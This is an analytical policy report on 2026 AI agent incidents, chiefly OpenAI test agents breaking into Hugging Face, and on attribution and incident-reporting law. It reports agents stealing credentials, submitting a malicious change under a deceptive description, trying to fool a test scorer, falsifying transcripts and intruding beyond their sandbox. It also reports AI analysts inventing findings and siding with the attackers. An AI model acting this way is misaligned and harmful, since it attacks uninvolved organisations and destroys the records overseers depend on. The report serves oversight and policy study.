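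To check whether the larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the messages in the period. Many transcripts still lacked small parts, often because an agent's computing environment had restarted and wiped its recent history. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the team estimated the times and tested the method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

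Three people could not have read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. If the average was 3 million, the whole set would contain about 3.9 billion tokens, or roughly 2.9 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century to finish.

The team therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models used in the attack. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the AI analyst did not make clear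 that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues spot-checked the work but believe they missed some errors. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific sign of it. Having a model from another developer read the same material would have been a useful check, because two unrelated models are less likely to share a bias toward the attackers, but the investigators would still have had to trust software with most of the reading.

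The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The cases the team found were small and obvious, but the true share may be higher because skillful falsification is harder to find. Investigators can no longer assume that a transcript is a neutral record, so transcripts need protection from the agents they describe. A flight recorder is useful partly because the pilots cannot rewrite it. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security.

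For now, the best safeguard is to compare a transcript with a record that the agent could not reach. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on July 13, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access then. A court could give much more weight to a point that the victim's logs confirm than to one supported only by a transcript.

### Why the agents attacked

In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive was instead to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks as intended, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI had never switched on such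 a check.

The agents' written reasons support this finding, and so does the fact that they already had a way to produce the answers and so had little need to steal them. Telling the agents truthfully how OpenAI would score them might therefore have removed the reason for the attack, whereas securing the answers better would not have.

Some of the causes fit easily into Ezell and colleagues' groups, although the team did not use that framework. The false belief about the scorer was a cognitive cause. Impossible tasks were a contextual cause, as the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. OpenAI's own report supports this. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their board came from the hardest 22%.

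The investigation barely covers system causes. One OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents had been trained to work with other agents, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board. The team had no mandate to pursue this. Forlini points out that OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, although Wijk and colleagues describe them in general terms. A developer trying to prevent a similar attack would know which kinds of task to avoid, but not which part of the training to change.

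### Who set the terms

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The investigation did not cover three of the subjects in that proposal: how training had produced the behavior, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the message boards agents had used during training since May and the agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Nearly all the evidence came from July 7 or later. The team also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes.

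OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the team's private version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

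Critics objected online to calling such a report independent, because OpenAI chose the questions, controlled the text, and could refuse to invite the same people back. One critic argued that the team should have withdrawn publicly once it realized that the agents had begun coordinating before the period it could study. Another wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

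Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They acknowledge that these concerns influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stand by their claims and conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and for inviting them back twice with more data.

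The defense is most convincing on the report's facts. The team contradicted the common explanation of the motive and reported that its own evidence contained falsified records, neither of which suggests a whitewash. Without the agreement, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agents were thinking. The acknowledgment about drafting raises more doubt about the report's tone and emphasis, since readers cannot compare it with the version the team would have written freely. The investigation was also limited to seven questions, so however careful it was, it could not reveal anything outside them.

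OpenAI has since given outsiders a different kind of access. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. That work may improve the evidence available after the next incident, but OpenAI could still decide who got access and what they saw.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

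Wijk and colleagues knew whose agents they were studying. Before investigating, a victim usually has to find out whose agents were involved, and can try three kinds of evidence to do so.

The simplest way to trace a request to an agent is through an identifier that the agent carries. Most automated visitors to a website announce a name, but the name is easy to forge, so it is about as trustworthy as the "OpenAIResearcher" signature on DseWiki. A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge. The developer signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. OpenAI began signing the web requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025. A valid signature is good evidence of where a request came from, but a missing one doesn't rule out an agent, because criminals will not sign their requests and an agent that has escaped its normal software may not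 either.

Investigators can turn next to network records. These show the internet address behind each connection, which leads to a company's network or a rented computer. But intruders often work through machines that belong to somebody else. OpenAI's agents did this too, running code on a cloud computer that another organization had rented from the company Modal and failed to secure. Tracing traffic from that machine would have led an investigator to Modal's customer, who was also a victim. To trace it further, the investigator would have needed the customer's logs, then logs from each earlier network, and each owner could have refused to share them or might have deleted them.

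Developers' own logs can shorten the search. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection in July because both had records of the same stolen credentials. A victim could look for such a match by sending every large developer a distinctive piece of evidence from the intrusion, such as a made-up account name, and asking each to search its transcripts for it. A match would be much stronger evidence than a shared date, but finding none would mean little if the developer kept no logs for that customer or the agents had altered them.

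None of this works well for models that anyone can download. The developer has no transcripts because the model runs on somebody else's computer. Whoever runs it can remove identifiers, switch off logging and delete the evidence. Researchers can test whether one model derives from another, but the tests require a copy of the suspect's model, which investigators are unlikely to have before they find the suspect. Even a perfect match might identify only a model that a million people have downloaded.

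Investigators must then rely on ordinary detective work, such as tracing payments for rented computers and looking for reused passwords and mistakes by the operator. On July 16, Hugging Face thought it might be in this situation.

### Lessons from cyberattacks

Governments have faced a similar problem in attributing cyber attacks for decades. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree and not purely technical. Technical specialists ask how the intruders got in and what tools they used. Other analysts combine those findings with knowledge of past operations to build a picture of the attacker. Officials ask who was responsible and why, and leaders must then decide what to say in public. Rid and Buchanan argue that governments put more effort into attribution when the political stakes are higher.

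Accurate technical observations can still lead investigators to blame the wrong party. In February 2018 an attack disrupted computer systems during the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Some features of the malicious code pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers at Kaspersky, a security company, found that someone had forged one of them. In October 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The early observations of the code had been accurate, but the attackers had designed it to suggest the wrong country.

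Political timing can also delay the announcement of a conclusion that analysts have already reached. NotPetya, a destructive program, spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017. According to the Washington Post, the CIA had concluded by November that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The British and American governments said so publicly in February 2018.

AI agents complicate the strategic question most. Analysts of cyberattacks often ask who stood to gain. Only agents trying to raise a test score stood to gain from the attack on Hugging Face, so an analyst who looked for a human sponsor would not have found one. Investigators now have to consider that no person may have intended an attack, and ask separately whether the developer was careless. The players in RAND's exercises wanted different responses to China, terrorists and a rogue agent, so they would have needed to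 answer the strategic question first.

A government could also order an attack and claim that an agent had escaped from a test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the unpredictability of AI behavior can give attackers plausible deniability. The agent's transcripts might contain the order and expose the lie, but the accused government would control them. Other countries would have to decide whether to believe the claim, and as with NotPetya, their decision would depend partly on what they were prepared to do next.

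### Harm that nobody investigates

All these methods begin with an event that somebody has already noticed, so they are much less useful for diffuse harm. The hypothetical chatbot described earlier adds 280 suicides a year to an expected 14,000. If an investigator picked one of the 14,280 deaths at random, there would be about a 2% chance (280/14,280) that the chatbot had caused it. A transcript could make a particular case more or less suspicious, but investigating deaths one at a time would be a very slow way to discover the excess.

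Forensic work can reveal more when every case contains the same identifiable mistake. The faulty loan model miscounted income in the same way each time, so carefully examining one wrong rejection could have exposed all 60,000. But the applicant would first have had to doubt a letter that gave a believable reason, and then persuade someone to investigate. The METR and Redwood team had $400,000 of computing credits to explain about one week of activity that two companies already knew was an attack, but nobody offers such resources to investigate a rejected loan.

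A regulator could instead check applications at random. If the lender wrongly rejected 3% of applications from people with several employers, a random sample of 100 such applications would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one wrong rejection. If these people made up a tenth of all applicants and the regulator did not know to single them out, it would need to check about 1,000 applications for the same chance. It would also have to compare the income in each file with the applicant's real earnings, because the lender's own records would look correct.

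## Incident reporting laws

Incident reporting laws require the company behind an AI system to tell the government when certain things go wrong, so regulators don't have to find every failure themselves, as they do when they sample loan files. Airlines, drug companies and hospitals have had such duties for decades, but they are new for AI developers. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of these duties for AI developers.

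### What the laws require

Three American states have passed reporting laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois has passed SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", the event that developers must report.

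The EU AI Act imposes two duties to report a "serious incident". Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

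Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission accepts as a way to comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other officials. Closed to the public | The office reviews the report, but need not investigate |
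| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State officials. Closed to the public | Not automatic |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The provider analyzes the cause |
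| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law | National authorities, which tell the Commission. The AI Office receives some reports directly | The provider investigates, and the authority must act within 7 days |

The reports also differ in what they must contain. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, California's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The European code requires much more, including the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and an analysis of the root cause. The provider can leave the root cause out of its first report, but must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving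 the incident.

Californians will learn little from the reports directly. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the versions sent to legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the state will publish yearly totals without names. The California Legislature authorized the attorney general to seek civil penalties from companies that break the law, but the attorney general cannot penalize a company for hiding an incident without knowing about it.

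### The start date of Article 73

The online text of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives a start date of August 2, 2026, which is still formally correct, but the article has almost nothing to apply to yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments that delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these rules now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

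The amendments left Article 73's start date unchanged. But Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows that they postponed the section that determines which systems count as high-risk. Until that section applies, no system clearly falls under the reporting duty.

Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a system already on the market by the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the faulty loan model described earlier went on sale in Europe in November 2027, its developer could sell the same version to another bank in 2029 and still have no duty to report. AI companies update their products often, so many systems will probably lose this exemption within a few years. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 in any case.

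Even under the full rules, the loan model's errors might never lead to a report. They do not kill anyone, and discrimination law does not usually treat having several employers as a protected characteristic. The developer would also have to notice the pattern before reporting it.

### The California triggers and the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 has four triggers, and any one of them is enough. The attack on Hugging Face clearly fails three.

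1. **Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The agents stole credentials, but nobody was hurt.
2. **A catastrophic risk materializes.** The law reserves this for events such as a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The harm to Hugging Face was nowhere near that.
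3. **The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.** OpenAI arguably did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This trigger requires no injury, but it has two further conditions. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

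The deception trigger is the only one in real dispute. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The evidence for deception became stronger on August 26, when the METR and Redwood investigation reported that agents had falsified some of their transcripts. Falsifying the developer's records looks much more like deception than breaking out of a sandbox does, though some of the falsification may have been aimed only at the test's scorer.

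Commentators disagree about the exemption for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

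The remaining condition is an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. The attack did limited damage, far short of 50 deaths, but the condition concerns risk, so it could still be met. The attack showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate against an uninvolved company without instructions, and it might have done much more harm to a hospital network. The law does not specify a baseline for the increase, so a company could argue that the risk had not increased because everyone already knew its models were good at hacking.

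California officials took the company-friendly view. Mission Local (2026) reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The public learned about the falsified transcripts 16 days later. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

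At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A state that receives no reports in a year cannot easily tell whether there were no critical incidents or companies did not report them.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, which might have revealed the agents' message board. But its definition of a reportable incident also depended on an increased risk of severe harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

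### Why Europe heard about it

OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organization. The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if no one is killed or injured. If OpenAI became aware of its agents' role on July 20, the deadline was July 25.

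*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording partly supports this concern, because its duties for general-purpose models generally apply to models that a company has put on the European market. Only one of the two models in the attack was already on the market. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 did not apply.

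The code of practice partly closes this gap, because its reporting commitments cover a model's whole life, including the period before release. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that has not signed must still obey Article 55, though it has more room to argue about what the article covers.

The EU rules also depend on harm. A provider must mention near misses that form a pattern connected with a serious incident, but a near miss alone does not trigger a report. OpenAI therefore had no clear duty to tell anyone in Europe on June 27, when its staff saw agents scanning the company's research network.

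### A report that needs its own findings

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the state laws is that they are circular. Reports are meant to give the government information about an incident, but a company owes no report until it has that kind of information itself. Suppose an engineer notices that an agent has reached a computer it was not supposed to reach. To decide whether the law requires a report, the company must know whether the agent was being deceptive and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe. To find out, it must investigate the agent's instructions and transcripts and the strength of the sandbox.

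California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company that has seen strange behavior but has not yet decided what it means can say that the period has not begun. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the scanning in June and advised letting the test continue. If a developer mistakenly judges an event harmless, SB 53 does not require it to let anyone check that judgment.

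European rules are less circular because they let a provider report an incident before it is sure of the cause, although they still require serious harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused the incident, and it accepts an incomplete first report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly covers cases where a provider reasonably suspects that its model led to a death or disrupted infrastructure.

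Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. Their examples are unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Their proposal would have covered the June scanning, but a requirement to report "unexpected" behavior is hard to enforce because a company could claim to have expected almost anything.

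A trigger based on observable facts would be easier to apply. For example, the law could require a report whenever an agent enters a computer system without its owner's permission. An engineer could tell on the first day whether this had happened, without knowing the agent's motives. The attack on Hugging Face would have qualified, as would the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. The messages on DseWiki might not have, because anyone could edit that site. A list of such triggers will always have gaps, so it would work best alongside a broader and vaguer rule for surprises.

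### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. Each one answers a problem that the 2026 incidents exposed, and each brings a difficulty of its own.

| Recommendation | Problem in 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI had no clear duty to report the scanning on June 27 | Too many reports |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Nearly all the known agent incidents happened there | Reports may reveal unreleased products |
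| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation | Few people are qualified |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent is whose | Hugging Face could not identify its attacker | Criminals can strip out identifiers |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Some business customers' transcripts last only 30 days | Stored conversations can leak |
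| Try out safe harbors for early, candid reports | The public learned about DseWiki from outside researchers | Careless companies may escape punishment |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share the lessons | OpenAI shut down a compromised service on July 5, but its agents were online again by July 8 | Shared details may help attackers |

Extending reporting laws to cover training and testing looks like the most valuable change for the burden it would add. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. A law that concentrates on released products would miss the period when surprises are most likely. A confidential report can describe what an agent did without explaining how the company trained it, which weakens the objection that reporting would expose trade secrets.

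### Too many reports

Near misses are a harder case because agents often try things they shouldn't, and the broad definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) would cover almost any attempt that could have caused harm.

A hypothetical example shows how near-miss reports could exceed an agency's capacity to review them. Suppose five developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 produces a near miss. That makes 50 reports a day, or about 18,000 a year. Ten reviewers, each handling one report per working day, would review about 2,200 a year, or 12%. If one report in 200 contained an important warning, there would be about 90 such warnings a year, and reviewers picking reports at random would see about 11 of them.

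Sorting the reports would help more than hiring more reviewers. The European code already lets providers group similar incidents. If 95% of the near misses repeated a known pattern and went into a monthly summary, about 900 would be left for individual review. Letting the developer do the sorting is risky, because OpenAI's staff, for example, might well have put the June scanning in the monthly summary.

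Arnold and Llerena also favor periodic reports for all but the most severe incidents. They note that METR and similar groups prefer these to reports tied to a product launch, which tempt companies to rush their assessments. A quarterly report would have been too slow to warn Hugging Face, but it could have shown officials by autumn that agents at several companies were escaping their test environments.

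### Companies that prefer not to look

Requiring companies to report the problems they find also gives them a reason to look less hard. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a company that must share the results of its risk assessments but can decide how thorough they are. The easiest way to comply is to run undemanding tests. A company that monitors its agents closely will also have more incidents to report than a careless rival, and the resulting headlines may make it look more dangerous.

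This is a serious objection to reporting duties on their own, and the usual answer is to require a minimum amount of monitoring or testing as well. A law could require developers to monitor a set share of their agents' transcripts or to run certain tests before using a new model internally. The European code moves in this direction by committing providers to track relevant information before anything goes wrong and to keep the documentation for at least five years, because evidence of the events leading up to an incident is easily lost.

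A minimum standard needs good checks to be effective. If inspectors could find unreported incidents by sampling transcripts at random, companies would have a strong reason to look for incidents themselves. OpenAI's costly search of its own stored records shows that there may be many to find.

### How aviation gets people to confess

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they were allowed to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

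The FAA responded by creating a voluntary system for reporting near misses. It soon concluded that pilots would be more candid with an agency that had no power over their licenses, so since 1976 it has paid NASA to run the system. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out warnings. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

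NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports, so its incentives do encourage reporting. Its effect on safety is harder to measure. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airliners also gained better radar and devices that warn pilots when the ground is close. Because the reports are voluntary, NASA cautions against using them to calculate how often any type of incident happens.

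Aircraft operators in the United States, including airlines, must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain other events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. These triggers are observable, so an operator can report a fire without first deciding whether it "demonstrates materially increased risk".

Other industries also combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses how compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

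Aviation is an imperfect model for AI, partly because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. An anonymous report about a near miss at Dulles could come from any of hundreds of crews, but if a report described thousands of agents writing messages on a German programming site, experts could probably guess the company. California's anonymized annual report will have the same weakness.

NASA's system also takes reports from individuals, whereas the AI laws rely mainly on companies. A channel for individuals might have helped with DseWiki, which some OpenAI employees say they knew about for weeks. SB 53 already protects certain employees who raise concerns, and anyone may send the state a report. But California officials must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review those from the public. An employee who risks a career to report an incident would probably want more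 than optional review.

### Safe harbors and secrecy

A safe harbor gives a company some protection from legal consequences if it reports promptly and honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. It also suggests a kind of bond, in which developers pay money up front and get it back in stages as they cooperate in good faith.

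It is difficult to decide how much protection a safe harbor should give. If it blocked all lawsuits, a company like Hugging Face would have to pay for its own cleanup after another company's mistake. A narrower version would bar the report itself as evidence but let victims sue using their own logs. Aviation's rule is narrower still, because it reduces the penalty for honest mistakes but doesn't protect people who cause an accident. GovAI recommends only a pilot program, which seems sensible while nobody knows how much protection developers need before they will report incidents.

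Companies also want their reports kept confidential, sometimes for good reasons. A detailed account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help criminals do the same, and a company that expects its report to become public will have its lawyers write a less candid one. Arnold and Llerena accept the case for confidentiality but argue that governments should share the reports more widely among themselves. Some state laws restrict this sharing, even though the federal government has most of the expertise on national security. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so American officials might learn about an American company's incident from the Commission.

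Keeping incident reports secret can harm people outside government, so officials may not notice the harm. Wikimedia found OpenAI's agents on its sites after outsiders had published what happened on DseWiki. A confidential report to California or EU officials would have given Wikimedia no reason to search. The reporting section of SB 53 also does not require developers to tell victims, so a company could comply fully while an organization its agents broke into remained unaware. A law could address much of this by requiring developers to notify victims at once and publish a short summary within a few months.

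### Who should investigate

Neither California nor the EU requires an independent investigation after a report. Article 73 of the EU AI Act leaves the investigation to the provider. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This restriction would make it harder for an update to destroy evidence a regulator needs.

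The July amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over some AI systems, chiefly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can order a company to keep data, demand access to a system and explanations of it, and appoint outside experts. Its officials can also enter business premises and copy records, but only inside the EU. Most frontier developers do their research in California, so the AI Office would have to rely on remote inspections and fines for withholding information.

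An independent body should investigate only a few cases a year. The team from METR and Redwood needed weeks to examine a single attack, and still did not cover how training had contributed. GovAI limits its recommendation to "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses. The investigators would need the power to choose cases themselves, because letting the developer decide what was serious enough would bring back the circularity that Arnold and Llerena describe.

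### The American federal government

The United States has no general federal law that requires developers to report AI incidents. Yeni Safak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in October that a new White House task force would review how companies tell federal authorities about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which is called the Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to make recommendations.

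In mid-October, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter. The next day, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored this demand. Yeni Safak's report described an approach based on voluntary standards. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on October 17, Clayton cited the visa applications that Anthropic's agents had filed as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He also said that an agent's autonomy does not excuse its developer, and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

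A federal rule could replace California's. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, even if companies then send no reports to the state. A broad federal rule would be an improvement, because the federal government can act on national security, which is mostly outside California's power. A federal rule with the same triggers as SB 53 would produce the same small number of reports and change only which office receives them.

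OpenAI has argued for going further. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company wanted California's rules to cover more than reporting.

### Which steps a report can repair

Of the five steps from a failure to a government response, reporting helps most with tracing harm to an AI system and then to an answerable party. A developer that reports its own agent identifies both. Hugging Face spent several days in July not knowing whom to suspect, and a prompt notice from OpenAI would have ended that search.

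How much time this saves depends on the deadline and on when the reporting period starts. If the law had covered near misses and OpenAI had recognized the scanning on June 27 as one, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by June 30, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, after the agents had entered.

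Reporting deadlines do not shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. Anthropic took roughly two months to notice its agent's false police tip, and only closer monitoring, not even a 24-hour reporting rule, would have reduced that delay.

Incident reporting does little about diffuse harm, because someone has to notice an incident before reporting it. The developer of a chatbot that slightly raises the suicide rate, for example, has no single event to report. A law could instead require developers to supply the usage data that an AI equivalent of the FDA's Sentinel system would need.

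Reports can also help people recognize a wider danger if someone reads them together. One escaped agent may look like a curiosity, but similar reports from three companies in a month would be harder to dismiss. Still, OpenAI failed to connect several warning signs that were in its own records by early July. A state office with less technical knowledge and only a one-paragraph summary would probably do no better unless it could ask questions.

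An incident report can do little to bring about the last step, government action. SB 53's reporting section requires California's officials to review the reports they receive and allows them to share those reports with others. It does not let them order a developer to stop a test, even if the report arrives while the agents are still running.

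## Government responses to the 2026 incidents

In August 2026 a California official said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over it. Apparently none of the agent incidents of 2026 killed anyone, but several were easy to understand once the developer had admitted them. They are therefore a test of whether a clear failure can lead governments to act when nobody has died.

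By early December, officials had opened inquiries, filed a lawsuit, signed a voluntary agreement and promised new laws. Apparently no government had yet adopted a binding rule for frontier developers in response to an agent incident.

### The record to early December

The last column of the table covers work that officials had begun before they learned of the incident.

| Date | Response | Kind | Incident officials cited | Already under way? |
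|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 4 | Three state legislators ask AI companies to agree on a pace of development | Words | Hugging Face | No, but all three had written AI safety laws |
| By September 6 | California's attorney general investigates OpenAI | Inquiry | Hugging Face | No, but OpenAI had owed the state security commitments since 2025 |
| By September 11 | Senator Josh Hawley investigates OpenAI | Inquiry | Hugging Face | No |
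| September 24 | Australia sets the terms of a rapid review | Inquiry | Medicare portal | No, but it fed into AI standards already in preparation |
| September 29 | President Trump and six companies sign an accord | Voluntary agreement | Unclear | Unclear |
| September 30 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms that it is investigating AI developers | Inquiry | Unclear | Yes, reportedly |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | New task force | Unclear at first, later Anthropic's disclosures | No |
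| October 12 | An Australian parliamentary committee recommends independent checks | Recommendation | Medicare portal | Yes, since August |
| Mid-October | Three US agencies publish practices for handling agent incidents | Voluntary guidance | Unclear | Probably |
| November 10 | Australia accepts 18 recommendations and promises a regulator | Promise of binding rules | Medicare portal | Partly |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Lawsuit under existing law | Hugging Face | It grew out of the September investigation |
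| November 25 | Australia passes the Digital Duty of Care Act | Binding law | None, it concerns online harms | Yes, since 2024 |
| By December 2 | The Australian committee makes 46 final recommendations | Recommendation | Medicare portal, in its October letter | Yes, since August |

### From a statement to a lawsuit

The three legislators were Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they called the behavior of OpenAI's agents "a warning shot to us all". They wanted the leading companies, which had no obligation to respond, to negotiate a pace of development and let outsiders verify that everyone kept to it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not mean the agreement to replace government action.

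Senator Hawley's inquiry followed within a week, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The FTC's investigation is weaker evidence that the attack prompted officials to act, because Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. An official at the commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed the investigation to Reuters on September 30.

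Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, in an agreement that had already bound the company to security commitments. His office served a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later.

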